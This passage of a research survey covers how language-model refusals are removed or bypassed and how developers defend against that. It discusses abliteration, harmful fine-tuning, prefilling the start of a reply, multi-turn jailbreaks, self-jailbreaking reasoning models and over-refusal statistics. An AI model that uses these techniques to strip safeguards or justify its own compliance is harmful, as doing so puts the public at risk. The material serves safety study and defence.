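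Louck's defence restricts the assistant's actions but not its answers, so an untrusted note can still bias what it writes. The defence also gives full authority to information from the user. If an assistant saved part of a user's own jailbreak, the monitor would label it as trusted. The defence protects users from third parties, so it addresses prompt injection more than jailbreaking.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also restricts answers. It hides outside text from the main model until the user or a checking model approves the exact content. On a benchmark of planted instructions, Jiang, Bai and colleagues observed no successful attacks. Once a value has been approved for a tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool without asking. This reduces the number of confirmations but also lets a mistaken approval persist. PerMIT treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it also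 doesn't protect against a user's own jailbreak.

### Training on conversation logs

Old conversations can also affect later sessions if a provider uses them as training data. OpenAI's policy is not to train on developers' API data without explicit consent, but a provider's terms for its consumer chatbot may differ. Most people in the survey of chatbot users did not know whether providers used their conversations for training or whether they could opt out.

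For a logged jailbreak to weaken a later model, the provider would have to include the conversation in the training data and train the model to imitate the harmful reply. The effect would also have to survive the rest of training, including any later refusal training. A provider could prevent this by removing harmful replies from its logs before training.

A developer could instead use the same log to make the next model safer, by keeping the attack text and replacing the harmful reply with a refusal for the model to imitate. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small model against many-shot jailbreaking in much the same way, and it became more resistant. But they built their training set for that purpose, so their result does not show what training on ordinary conversation logs would do.

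The memory experiments can't answer the question either, because they left the weights unchanged. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with jailbroken conversations in its data and one without, and compare their refusals in new sessions. Only a provider could run that test on its full logs. Training on logs could plausibly carry a session's effects into the weights, but without this comparison the actual effect is unknown.

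## How changing the weights removes refusals permanently

Researchers have repeatedly measured the loss of refusals caused by deliberate changes to the weights, unlike the effect of training on conversation logs.

### Three routes to the same behaviour

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three methods to remove refusals from two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

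The most direct method is to train the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Each training step changes the weights to make such answers more likely.

Training by reward uses harmful requests without example answers. The model writes several replies, and a second model scores them, giving higher scores to those that break the safety rules more seriously. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers use the same kind of reinforcement learning to make models safer, but they reward the opposite behavior.

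The last method, abliteration, edits the weights directly. Harmful and harmless requests produce activations in a model that differ along a particular direction, and refusals depend heavily on this direction. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. Abliteration changes the weights so that the edited layers can no longer add anything along the refusal direction. Later research cited by Kabir and Tiganj suggests that refusals can involve several independent directions, so suppressing one may not remove all refusals.

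Software can suppress the refusal direction temporarily by removing it from the activations while the model runs. Refusals return when the software stops doing this. Activation capping, the defence that keeps a model near its Assistant persona, is temporary for the same reason. Abliteration instead edits the weights to suppress the direction, so anyone who later loads the edited file gets the changed behaviour, even with ordinary software.

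All three methods brought both models close to the top of a five-point scale of harmful compliance. When Kabir and Tiganj rewarded a model for complying with only one category of harmful request, it usually complied with the others too, averaging about 4.6 out of 5 across 16 categories. Even narrow training can therefore remove refusals in general, whereas a conversational jailbreak may work for only one request.

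### Whether the changed models still recognise harm

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the changed models to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. The models trained by reward still rated the requests as serious violations that a safe assistant should refuse, much as the original models did, even though they complied when asked to answer. The models trained on examples had largely lost the ability to judge harm. Abliteration weakened this ability in Qwen but hardly affected it in Llama.

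Next, the researchers tested whether an instruction to reflect on safety standards before answering would restore refusals. In the models trained by reward, the instruction cut the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. In those trained on examples, it cut the score from 4.8 to 4.1 for Qwen and from 4.9 to 2.5 for Llama.

The reminder barely affected the Qwen model trained on examples, but it lowered the score of the Llama model trained on examples by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points for the Llama model trained by reward. Only the Qwen results therefore support the paper's conclusion that models trained on examples barely respond to the reminder, unlike models trained by reward.

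Damage to the model might explain the Llama result. Training on examples left Llama barely able to do school mathematics, so some of its low harmfulness scores after the reminder may reflect confused answers rather than refusals. These scores alone can't distinguish the two. The table shows the mathematics scores and how often each version wrongly accepted questions about things that don't exist.

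| Version | Qwen, mathematics | Llama, mathematics | Qwen, false acceptance | Llama, false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 76.9% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Trained on examples | 74.6% | 2.4% | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| Trained by reward | 83.7% | 77.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Abliterated | 84.7% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 12.5% |

Training by reward preserved the models' mathematical ability but made them comply with almost any request. They made up facts about nonexistent things and claimed to have taken actions they had no tools for. Some further training cut the rate of such false acceptance to 78.8% in Qwen and 2.0% in Llama, but the models still complied with harmful requests nearly as often as before.

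A compliant answer may therefore be useless to an attacker. In another test, Kabir and Tiganj counted an answer only if it complied and its content passed a check. The original Llama succeeded on 21.8% of requests, the one trained on examples on 30.9%, the abliterated one on 60.0%, and the one trained by reward on 66.4%. Most of this difference had not shown in the near-maximum scores on the five-point scale.

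The methods also differed in how easily the researchers could undo their effects. Restoring the original refusal direction while the model ran brought back many refusals in the abliterated models, some in the models trained by reward, and almost none in the models trained on examples. The activations of the models trained on examples had also changed the most overall, so there was probably no single change to reverse.

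These comparisons come from two small models, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs. They had to train longer on examples to get the same level of harmful compliance as training with rewards, and the longer training did more damage to the model. Some of the apparent difference between the methods may therefore come from the amount of training.

### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. For example, a company might train a model to summarise messages and find that it now answers dangerous questions it used to refuse.

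Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied the role of the original safety data. Companies rarely publish theirs, so the researchers built their own chat models from Llama 2 7B. Before further fine-tuning, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 63.3% of test requests, while one trained on about 7,800 safety examples did so for 3.3%. Fine-tuning the safety-trained model on general instructions raised its rate to 32.3%, and fine-tuning it on message summaries instead raised it to 29.7%. Harmless fine-tuning therefore undid about half of the benefit of safety training.

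The researchers suspected that safety training would be less durable if its examples resembled the data used for later fine-tuning. They trained some models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to that data and others on the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the first group gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time and the second 39.7%. After fine-tuning on message summaries, the rates were 39.0% and 35.7%.

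Similarity seems to matter, but less than the amount of safety data. With only 1,000 safety examples, models gave harmful answers to 45% to 56% of requests after the same training on general instructions. Randomly selected safety examples led to more harmful answers than the most similar ones did. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that providers choose a model whose safety data differ from the customer's data, and keep the safety data private so that attackers can't exploit the overlap.

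A harmless training example can conflict with earlier safety training by moving the weights in a direction that makes refusals less likely. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with, from zero to 83.0%. Choosing examples that conflicted less with the safety training reduced the rate to 54.2%.

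Training a model to reason step by step, often on mathematics or programming problems, can also remove refusals. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the versions trained to reason complied with 60% to 95%. These rates include some mildly harmful answers, because the judge rated each answer's harm from 1 to 5 and the researchers set a low threshold of 2.

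In many cases, the models produced their own justifications for complying. When asked how to steal customers' card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the request didn't mention this. In jailbreaks that use role-play or professional framing, the user supplies such justifications. Yong and Bach found that models justified their own compliance, which they call self-jailbreaking, in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model.

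The models could still classify the same requests as safe or unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy. In one model that Yong and Bach examined closely, reasoning training had strengthened an internal direction linked to compliance. As the model generated excuses for complying, its activations also represented the request as less harmful. Shifting the activations back towards representing the request as harmful could restore refusals.

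Yong and Bach's results complicate the comparison between training on examples and training by reward. Some of their models had learned reasoning only by imitating examples, yet still recognised harm, so imitation alone doesn't explain why Kabir and Tiganj's models lost that ability. The harmful content of Kabir and Tiganj's examples or the amount of training may have mattered more.

### What "permanent" means

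A permanent change to the weights affects one copy of the model and any copies made from it. If a company fine-tunes a model in a way that weakens its refusals, then installs it in ten products, the refusals are weaker in all ten.

A person who abliterates a downloaded model changes only their own copy, so anyone who downloads the provider's original still gets a model with its refusals intact. Fine-tuning through a provider's service also leaves the original unchanged, because the provider keeps the customer's version separate from the model that everyone else uses.

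Anyone who has an altered copy can usually restore its refusals by going back to the original weights or repeating the refusal training, though retraining may not restore exactly the same behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods put all the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones, so removing the adapter restores the earlier model.

Repair works well for accidental damage because the company wants to restore the model's refusals. Someone who removed them deliberately has no reason to restore them, and nobody else can repair a private copy without access to it.

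### Protecting a fine-tuning service

Inspecting a customer's examples before training can catch openly harmful material, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples that weaken refusals usually pass the filters. Attackers can also disguise harmful training data to get past moderation, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues note in *TamperBench* (2026).

Another defence is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. This reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 2.7% in the model that Hsiung and colleagues trained on message summaries, but only from 32.3% to 21.7% in the one trained on general instructions. For general instructions, a related method that ties the safety examples to a trigger reduced harmful answers to 3.7%.

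Both methods worked less well against deliberate attacks. When the customer's data consisted of harmful requests and answers, the model gave harmful answers 64.0% of the time without a defence. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to 44.3%, and the trigger method to 27.3%.

Safety examples can also prevent reasoning training from weakening a model's refusals. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to one model's training data, and the model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests while keeping its reasoning ability. Adding so few examples takes a developer little effort, but Yong and Bach tested the method against accidental loss of refusals, not deliberate attempts to remove them.

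In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider temporarily jailbreak the model with an adapter before training it on the customer's data. Training changes the weights most when the model's output is far from the target. A jailbroken model already gives harmful answers, so training on harmful examples changes its weights little, but it can still learn the customer's real task.

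The customer's training goes into a second adapter. The provider then removes the first adapter, which held the temporary jailbreak, to restore the original refusals, and adds a third to strengthen them. Ham and colleagues found that both harmful and harmless training data normally moved the weights of Llama 3 8B away from safety, but barely did so with the temporary jailbreak in place. They also report better safety and task performance than earlier methods, with little extra computing. Like the other defences for fine-tuning services, this one works only if the provider controls the training.

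### Making an open-weight model hard to change

The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any protection before release. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals survive later changes to the weights, for example by simulating those changes during safety training.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each model and attack, they searched for the version of the attack that produced the highest-scoring answers without lowering the model's result on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Without that limit, one model's result fell from 59% to 18%, and harmful answers from a model that impaired may not be much use.

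At least one attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 and left most of its ability intact. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, reached similar scores in preliminary tests, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

The defences made little difference. One of them, TAR, reduced Llama's highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, though the model also got more questions wrong. Another defence, CRL, preserved Llama's knowledge and reduced the average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it didn't reduce the average harm after malicious tampering.

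Published defences may have looked stronger partly because their developers tested them against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result in other researchers' tests was several hundred. None of the defences withstood Hossain and colleagues' full attack, but they also tried a weaker one, with less training and mostly harmless data. After they tuned one defence for this weaker attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another.

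Current tamper-resistant training may therefore help against accidental damage and low-effort attacks, but developers have little reason to expect refusals to survive a determined attempt to remove them.

Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less of it. Hossain and colleagues mention such methods as an alternative but tested only defences that rely on refusals. Filtering seems most promising for specialised knowledge that a model doesn't need for ordinary tasks. It would be harder to apply to hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A filtered model could still learn dangerous material from later training or from documents in its context.

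### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A provider's filters run on its own servers, so they don't cover a model that someone has downloaded. The provider also can't see the conversations, close the user's account or make the user install a safer version. It can stop offering the download, but existing copies keep working and people can share them.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI spent two weeks testing its highly capable model GLM-5.3 with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then released the weights under a permissive licence. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

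Tests by Fasano and colleagues give reason to take GLM-5.3's abilities seriously, although they work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and keeps its own weights private. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 of 410. The difference could be due to chance. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200.

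Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to change the weights themselves. Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The number doesn't show how many people used them or for what purpose, and many of the models may be versions of the same few originals. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for cyberattacks and removed one in October, but others with similar descriptions remained, and the company didn't explain why.

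Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Taking such models out of a public library would make them harder to find but would not affect the copies people already have.

### The case for releasing weights

Critics worry that companies lose control of these models, but many users see that as the main attraction. Vonk, who often recommends running models locally, values them because no company can withdraw them, raise their price or quietly change how they work. A hospital or a small business can keep its data on its own machines and rely on the same model for years.

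Open weights also make safety research possible outside the companies that build the models. Researchers needed access to activations to find the Assistant Axis and to examine what happens during a Crescendo attack, and they needed access to the weights to experiment with removing refusals. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people defend systems as well as attack them.

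A model without refusals also has legitimate uses. Security testers, for example, may well want one that doesn't refuse ordinary parts of their work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safety training, calls that training "censorship" and says removing it simply gives the user a machine that answers questions. Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about it.

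Critics of restrictions also argue that the predicted harm has not appeared. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on October 6 that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often don't know which model an attacker used.

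Keeping the strongest models closed may only delay the spread of their abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A column in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models from criminals and should concentrate on securing computer systems.

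A delay of several months can still help if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The case for waiting is strongest when a model has a new and dangerous ability, because a developer can release the weights later but can't take them back.

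## How refusal training responds to conversational jailbreaks

A developer can respond to a conversational jailbreak by changing the model's weights to make refusals more likely. The jailbreak normally ends with the session, but the change affects every later conversation with the new version of the model, including conversations with people who have never tried to jailbreak it.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

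Developers usually begin refusal training by pairing harmful requests with refusals and training the model to imitate the refusals. They also include harmless requests with helpful answers in the same data, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The next stage is preference training, in which each example contains a better and a worse reply to the same request. Training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores replies written by the language model.

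Developers can add newly discovered jailbreaks to either stage. *MUSE* (2025) automates this for multi-turn attacks. A program searches for conversations that jailbreak the model, and the model then rewrites each harmful reply into a safer one. The two replies become a preference pair, with the conversation as their context. The data also includes earlier turns that the search found risky, so the model can learn to respond more safely before the final request.

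Once the developer releases the new weights, one fix can stop a jailbreak for millions of users. But a clumsy fix also makes the model worse for all of them, while an attacker whose jailbreak stops working can look for another.

### Why a fix misses other jailbreaks

A model trained to refuse one version of a jailbreak may still comply with another, as with the disguises described earlier. It may also miss a harmful goal that is only implied.

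*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both were safe in every test where the harmful goal appeared directly in the text. When they had to infer the goal from scattered fragments, 18% of one version's replies and 45% of the other's were unsafe. Multi-turn attacks often rely on this kind of inference.

Models also have to respond well once they recognise harm. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, 2026) tested mostly older models on identifying unsafe content, handling it appropriately and keeping a consistent position over several turns. They scored highest on identification and generally lower on the other two. *TRACE* (2026) cites this benchmark and another as evidence that safe behaviour on individual turns doesn't guarantee a safe conversation.

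### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a more specific weakness in Llama 2 and Gemma chat models. Safety training had mainly changed how their replies began. The paper compared each chat model with its base version, which had only learned to predict text. When both were given a harmful answer one token at a time, their predictions were very different for the first few tokens but similar after that.

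The probability of a harmful reply can be split into two parts:

**P(whole reply) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)**

Suppose the first token of the reply has a 50% chance of appearing, and the rest has an 80% chance of following once that token is there. The whole reply then has a 40% chance. If training cuts the first token's chance to 0.1% and leaves the second probability alone, the chance of the whole reply falls to 0.08%. The model will look very safe in ordinary tests, but if an attacker can get the first token into the reply, the rest still has an 80% chance of following.

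Qi and colleagues wrote the first words of models' replies and found that these words strongly affected whether the models gave harmful answers. The text-prediction version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with a short apology and refusal. The chat version normally gave almost no harmful answers, but the rate rose to 42.1% when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when they supplied 40.

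Ordinary training tends to produce this weakness. People who write example refusals have the model refuse from the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise the text that would follow one.

To fix this, the researchers deliberately wrote such unnatural examples. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests, with half of the training examples starting partway into a harmful answer and then switching to a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. After this training, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was given 40. On one test set, the success rate of attack strings written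 by a program fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Protecting the opening of a response also helped against harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama on 100 harmful examples normally raised the attack success rate to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues penalised large changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. A provider could use this penalty in a fine-tuning service.

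Later methods try to extend safety further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training into stages. This suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as standard preference training, and the effect remained large well past the reply's opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts, partway through a reply, the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The model's activations at this marker separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at ordinary tokens.

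Some released models are still vulnerable when an attacker controls the start of the reply. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), this made attacks succeed 3.4 times as often on average. With one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it can consider whether a request breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to do this. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and had a model reason about them before answering. OpenAI filtered the results, removed the rules from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, so that the model had to learn the rules.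 Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Earlier training had also used written rules, but only to label or score replies, so models had to infer the rules from examples.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) gives the largest reported benefit of reasoning as a defense against multi-turn attacks. Young ran an automated attack with several parallel conversations against ten models, using 100 harmful requests for each. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests with Kimi K2 and 42% with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture but reasons at length before answering. Successful attacks took an average of 1.6 turns on Kimi K2 and 17.2 on Kimi K2 Thinking.

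Young attributes the difference to reasoning, but the developer, Moonshot AI, released the two as separate models, so differences in training could also have contributed. The study tested only one such pair, and the same model wrote the attacks and was the main judge. A second judge agreed with it on 78.8% of 500 sampled conversations. A drop of 55 percentage points is too large to dismiss as a judging error, but other models may not benefit as much.

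Other studies found less benefit or none. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that models were easier to jailbreak with their thinking mode on. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that the decision to refuse usually came very early in four open-weight reasoning models. A simple classifier could use the activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would refuse, with about 76% to 88% accuracy when refusals and compliance were weighted equally.

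They also cut the reasoning short at various points and generated several answers from each. After the first fifth of the reasoning, nearly all the answers from the same point agreed on whether to refuse. Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. None of the four models became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues didn't test multi-turn attacks, and their models were much smaller than Kimi K2, so their results don't contradict Young's. But the results make it less likely that reasoning alone would protect a model that hasn't learned to use it for safety.

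### Partial answers in place of flat refusals

Models trained with refusals often answer or refuse based on what the user seems to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 received two versions of a technical question about pyrotechnics, both asking for the same information. The model fully answered the version that read like a calculation and refused the more suspicious one. A developer who relies on refusals has to either block such questions entirely or sometimes give dangerous details to people who hide their intentions.

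The researchers, who work at OpenAI, propose training the model to give as much help as it safely can. They call this safe-completion training. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. The model therefore learns to prefer the general explanation. Minor violations lower the safety score only partly.

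OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. GPT-5's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher on requests with malicious intent. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On risky biology questions, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in whether they used safe-completion or refusal training. The gain from safe-completion training was mostly in helpfulness. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

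Most of the test requests came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than determined attackers. Safe-completion training bases the reward on the content of the answer, so inventing an innocent reason for a request should be less useful. The training doesn't directly address session splitting, where an attacker combines replies that are each acceptable on their own.

### Training on whole conversations

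Another approach is to train on the kind of conversation that multi-turn attackers use. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on the same mixture of multi-turn attacks and harmless conversations. In their own method, the model assesses the user's intent, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. This makes use of the weakness that Qi and colleagues found, because if the opening largely determines what follows, a decision written there can protect the rest of the reply.

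One version of the method uses a simple rule to reward the correct decision during training. It needs no judge because the researchers know whether each training conversation began from a harmful or harmless request. The other version uses a classifier to judge the final reply and also lets the model redirect the user to something safe.

The table gives the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks. It also gives the share of harmless requests refused on XSB, a test made of requests that sound harmful.

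| Added training | Llama 3.1 8B, safe | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen3 8B, safe | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 15.6% |
| Examples of safe replies | 75.9% | 45.6% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| Preference pairs | 69.4% | 34.4% | 80.2% | 39.4% |
| Decision first, rule as reward | 90.4% | 54.4% | 93.4% | 56.8% |
| Decision first, classifier as reward | 92.9% | 50.0% | 87.6% | 42.6% |

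Writing the decision first gave the best protection on both models. The decision seems to matter most, because when the researchers removed it but kept the assessment of intent, the Llama model became less safe against human-written attacks than it had been before any added training.

With the rule as reward, Qwen refused more than half of the harmless requests on XSB (last column), up from about one in six. That seems larger than the modest loss of helpfulness Ma and colleagues describe. XSB's harmless requests are unusually hard to tell from harmful ones, so the rate in everyday use would be much lower. On XSTest, an easier set, refusals rose from 7.2% to 26.4%.

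The attacks were also fixed scripts that couldn't adapt to refusals. Even so, human-written attacks got unsafe replies 28.9% of the time from the best version of Llama and 24.8% from the best version of Qwen.

### Disrupting harmful internal states

Circuit breakers, the defence in the Crescendo activation study, come from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Training pushes the model's activations on harmful material away from the original model's, and keeps its activations on harmless material close to the original's. The method can interrupt a harmful answer partway through, so it doesn't depend on the answer's opening tokens.

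Results against multi-turn attacks vary widely. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a 54.2% success rate for Crescendo, while *D-Judge* (2026) reports 18.9% on the same kind of model and an average of 17.0% across five multi-turn attacks. The two studies used different test requests, and differences in judges or the number of retries may explain part of the gap.

Training on internal states evidently doesn't solve the problem of generalisation either. An early outside evaluation, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), warned that the original tests might have overestimated the defence, partly because hand-written jailbreaks could get past it. Ma and colleagues tested X-Boundary, a later method that also works on activations. After this training, 97.9% of Llama's replies were safe on new requests that used attack methods from the training data, but only 52.0% were safe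 on human-written attacks, up from 38.0% before training.

### The DeepSeek-V4-Pro test

In May 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

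One of the three jailbreaks had circulated on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded every time on V4-Pro without any changes. DeepSeek could have added it to the training data before releasing V4-Pro, but either didn't or didn't do so effectively. Another jailbreak controlled the start of the reply and succeeded 99.6% of the time, as expected if safety training is shallow.

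The test shows that a model can refuse every direct request and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Relying on refusal training alone is therefore risky, particularly for an open-weight model.

Good refusal training can make attacks much harder. Franco's automated search succeeded only about 5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, even without the extra filters of a finished product.

FAR.AI found similarly large differences between companies in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It took $58 to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested, and less than $300 to get it from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. They credit the strongest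 results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Since they tested those layers together, the results don't show how much of the protection came from refusal training.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Refusal training can make a model decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. The measured rate depends heavily on the test. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models consistently refused 0.4% to 2.8% of requests on XSTest. On FalseReject, a newer set designed to provoke mistaken refusals, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%.

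Some of these refusals come from a filter rather than the model's training. On another difficult set, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

Common tests may also miss some mistaken refusals. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studied requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. Because these requests involve breaking a rule, these tests don't count refusing them as a mistake, even when helping would be reasonable.

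Safer models usually refuse harmless requests more often. *Blind Refusal* cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 systems. Ri and colleagues found that added safety training mostly reduced either compliance with harmful requests or refusals of harmless ones while increasing the other. One method cut Qwen3 8B's compliance with difficult harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another cut GPT-OSS 20B's refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

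This trade-off may be avoidable. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting safety training earlier, while the model is still learning to predict text, made models refuse fewer ordinary requests. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to look up safety rules only when needed instead of memorising them. Qwen3 8B's average safety score rose from 68.9% to 99.0%, while its average over-refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 4.3%.

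The whole reduction in over-refusal came from one test, OR-Bench, and the training had used harmless requests from the same collection. Over-refusal rose slightly on the other four tests. The classifier that scored replies during training also graded the final results, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that classifier.

Developers have a reason to accept some successful jailbreaks as long as the training that prevents them also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and extra training cuts compliance with harmful requests from 20% to 10% but raises refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 2%. Out of a million requests, the training prevents 100 harmful answers and causes 9,990 more mistaken refusals, or about 100 for every harmful answer prevented. Users who are wrongly refused may give up or switch to a less safe model, and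 a determined attacker will try again.

Stricter refusal training is hard to justify if the harmful answers it would prevent are mostly mild or easy to find elsewhere, but much easier to justify if one answer could help someone make a biological weapon. The argument for tolerating some jailbreaks therefore supports stricter refusals for the most dangerous subjects and more permissive training for the rest.

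## How filters on inputs, outputs and whole conversations respond

A filter can stop a harmful answer that refusal training failed to prevent, and the provider can change it without retraining the main model. Each kind of filter covers only part of what happens, so providers usually run several together.

A filter also protects only the products that use it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read. But Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

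### What each filter sees and misses

An input filter checks the user's message before the model replies and can block an openly harmful request. It can't check what the model will do with the message, so a request that is disguised or scattered through a long text may look harmless until the model pieces it together.

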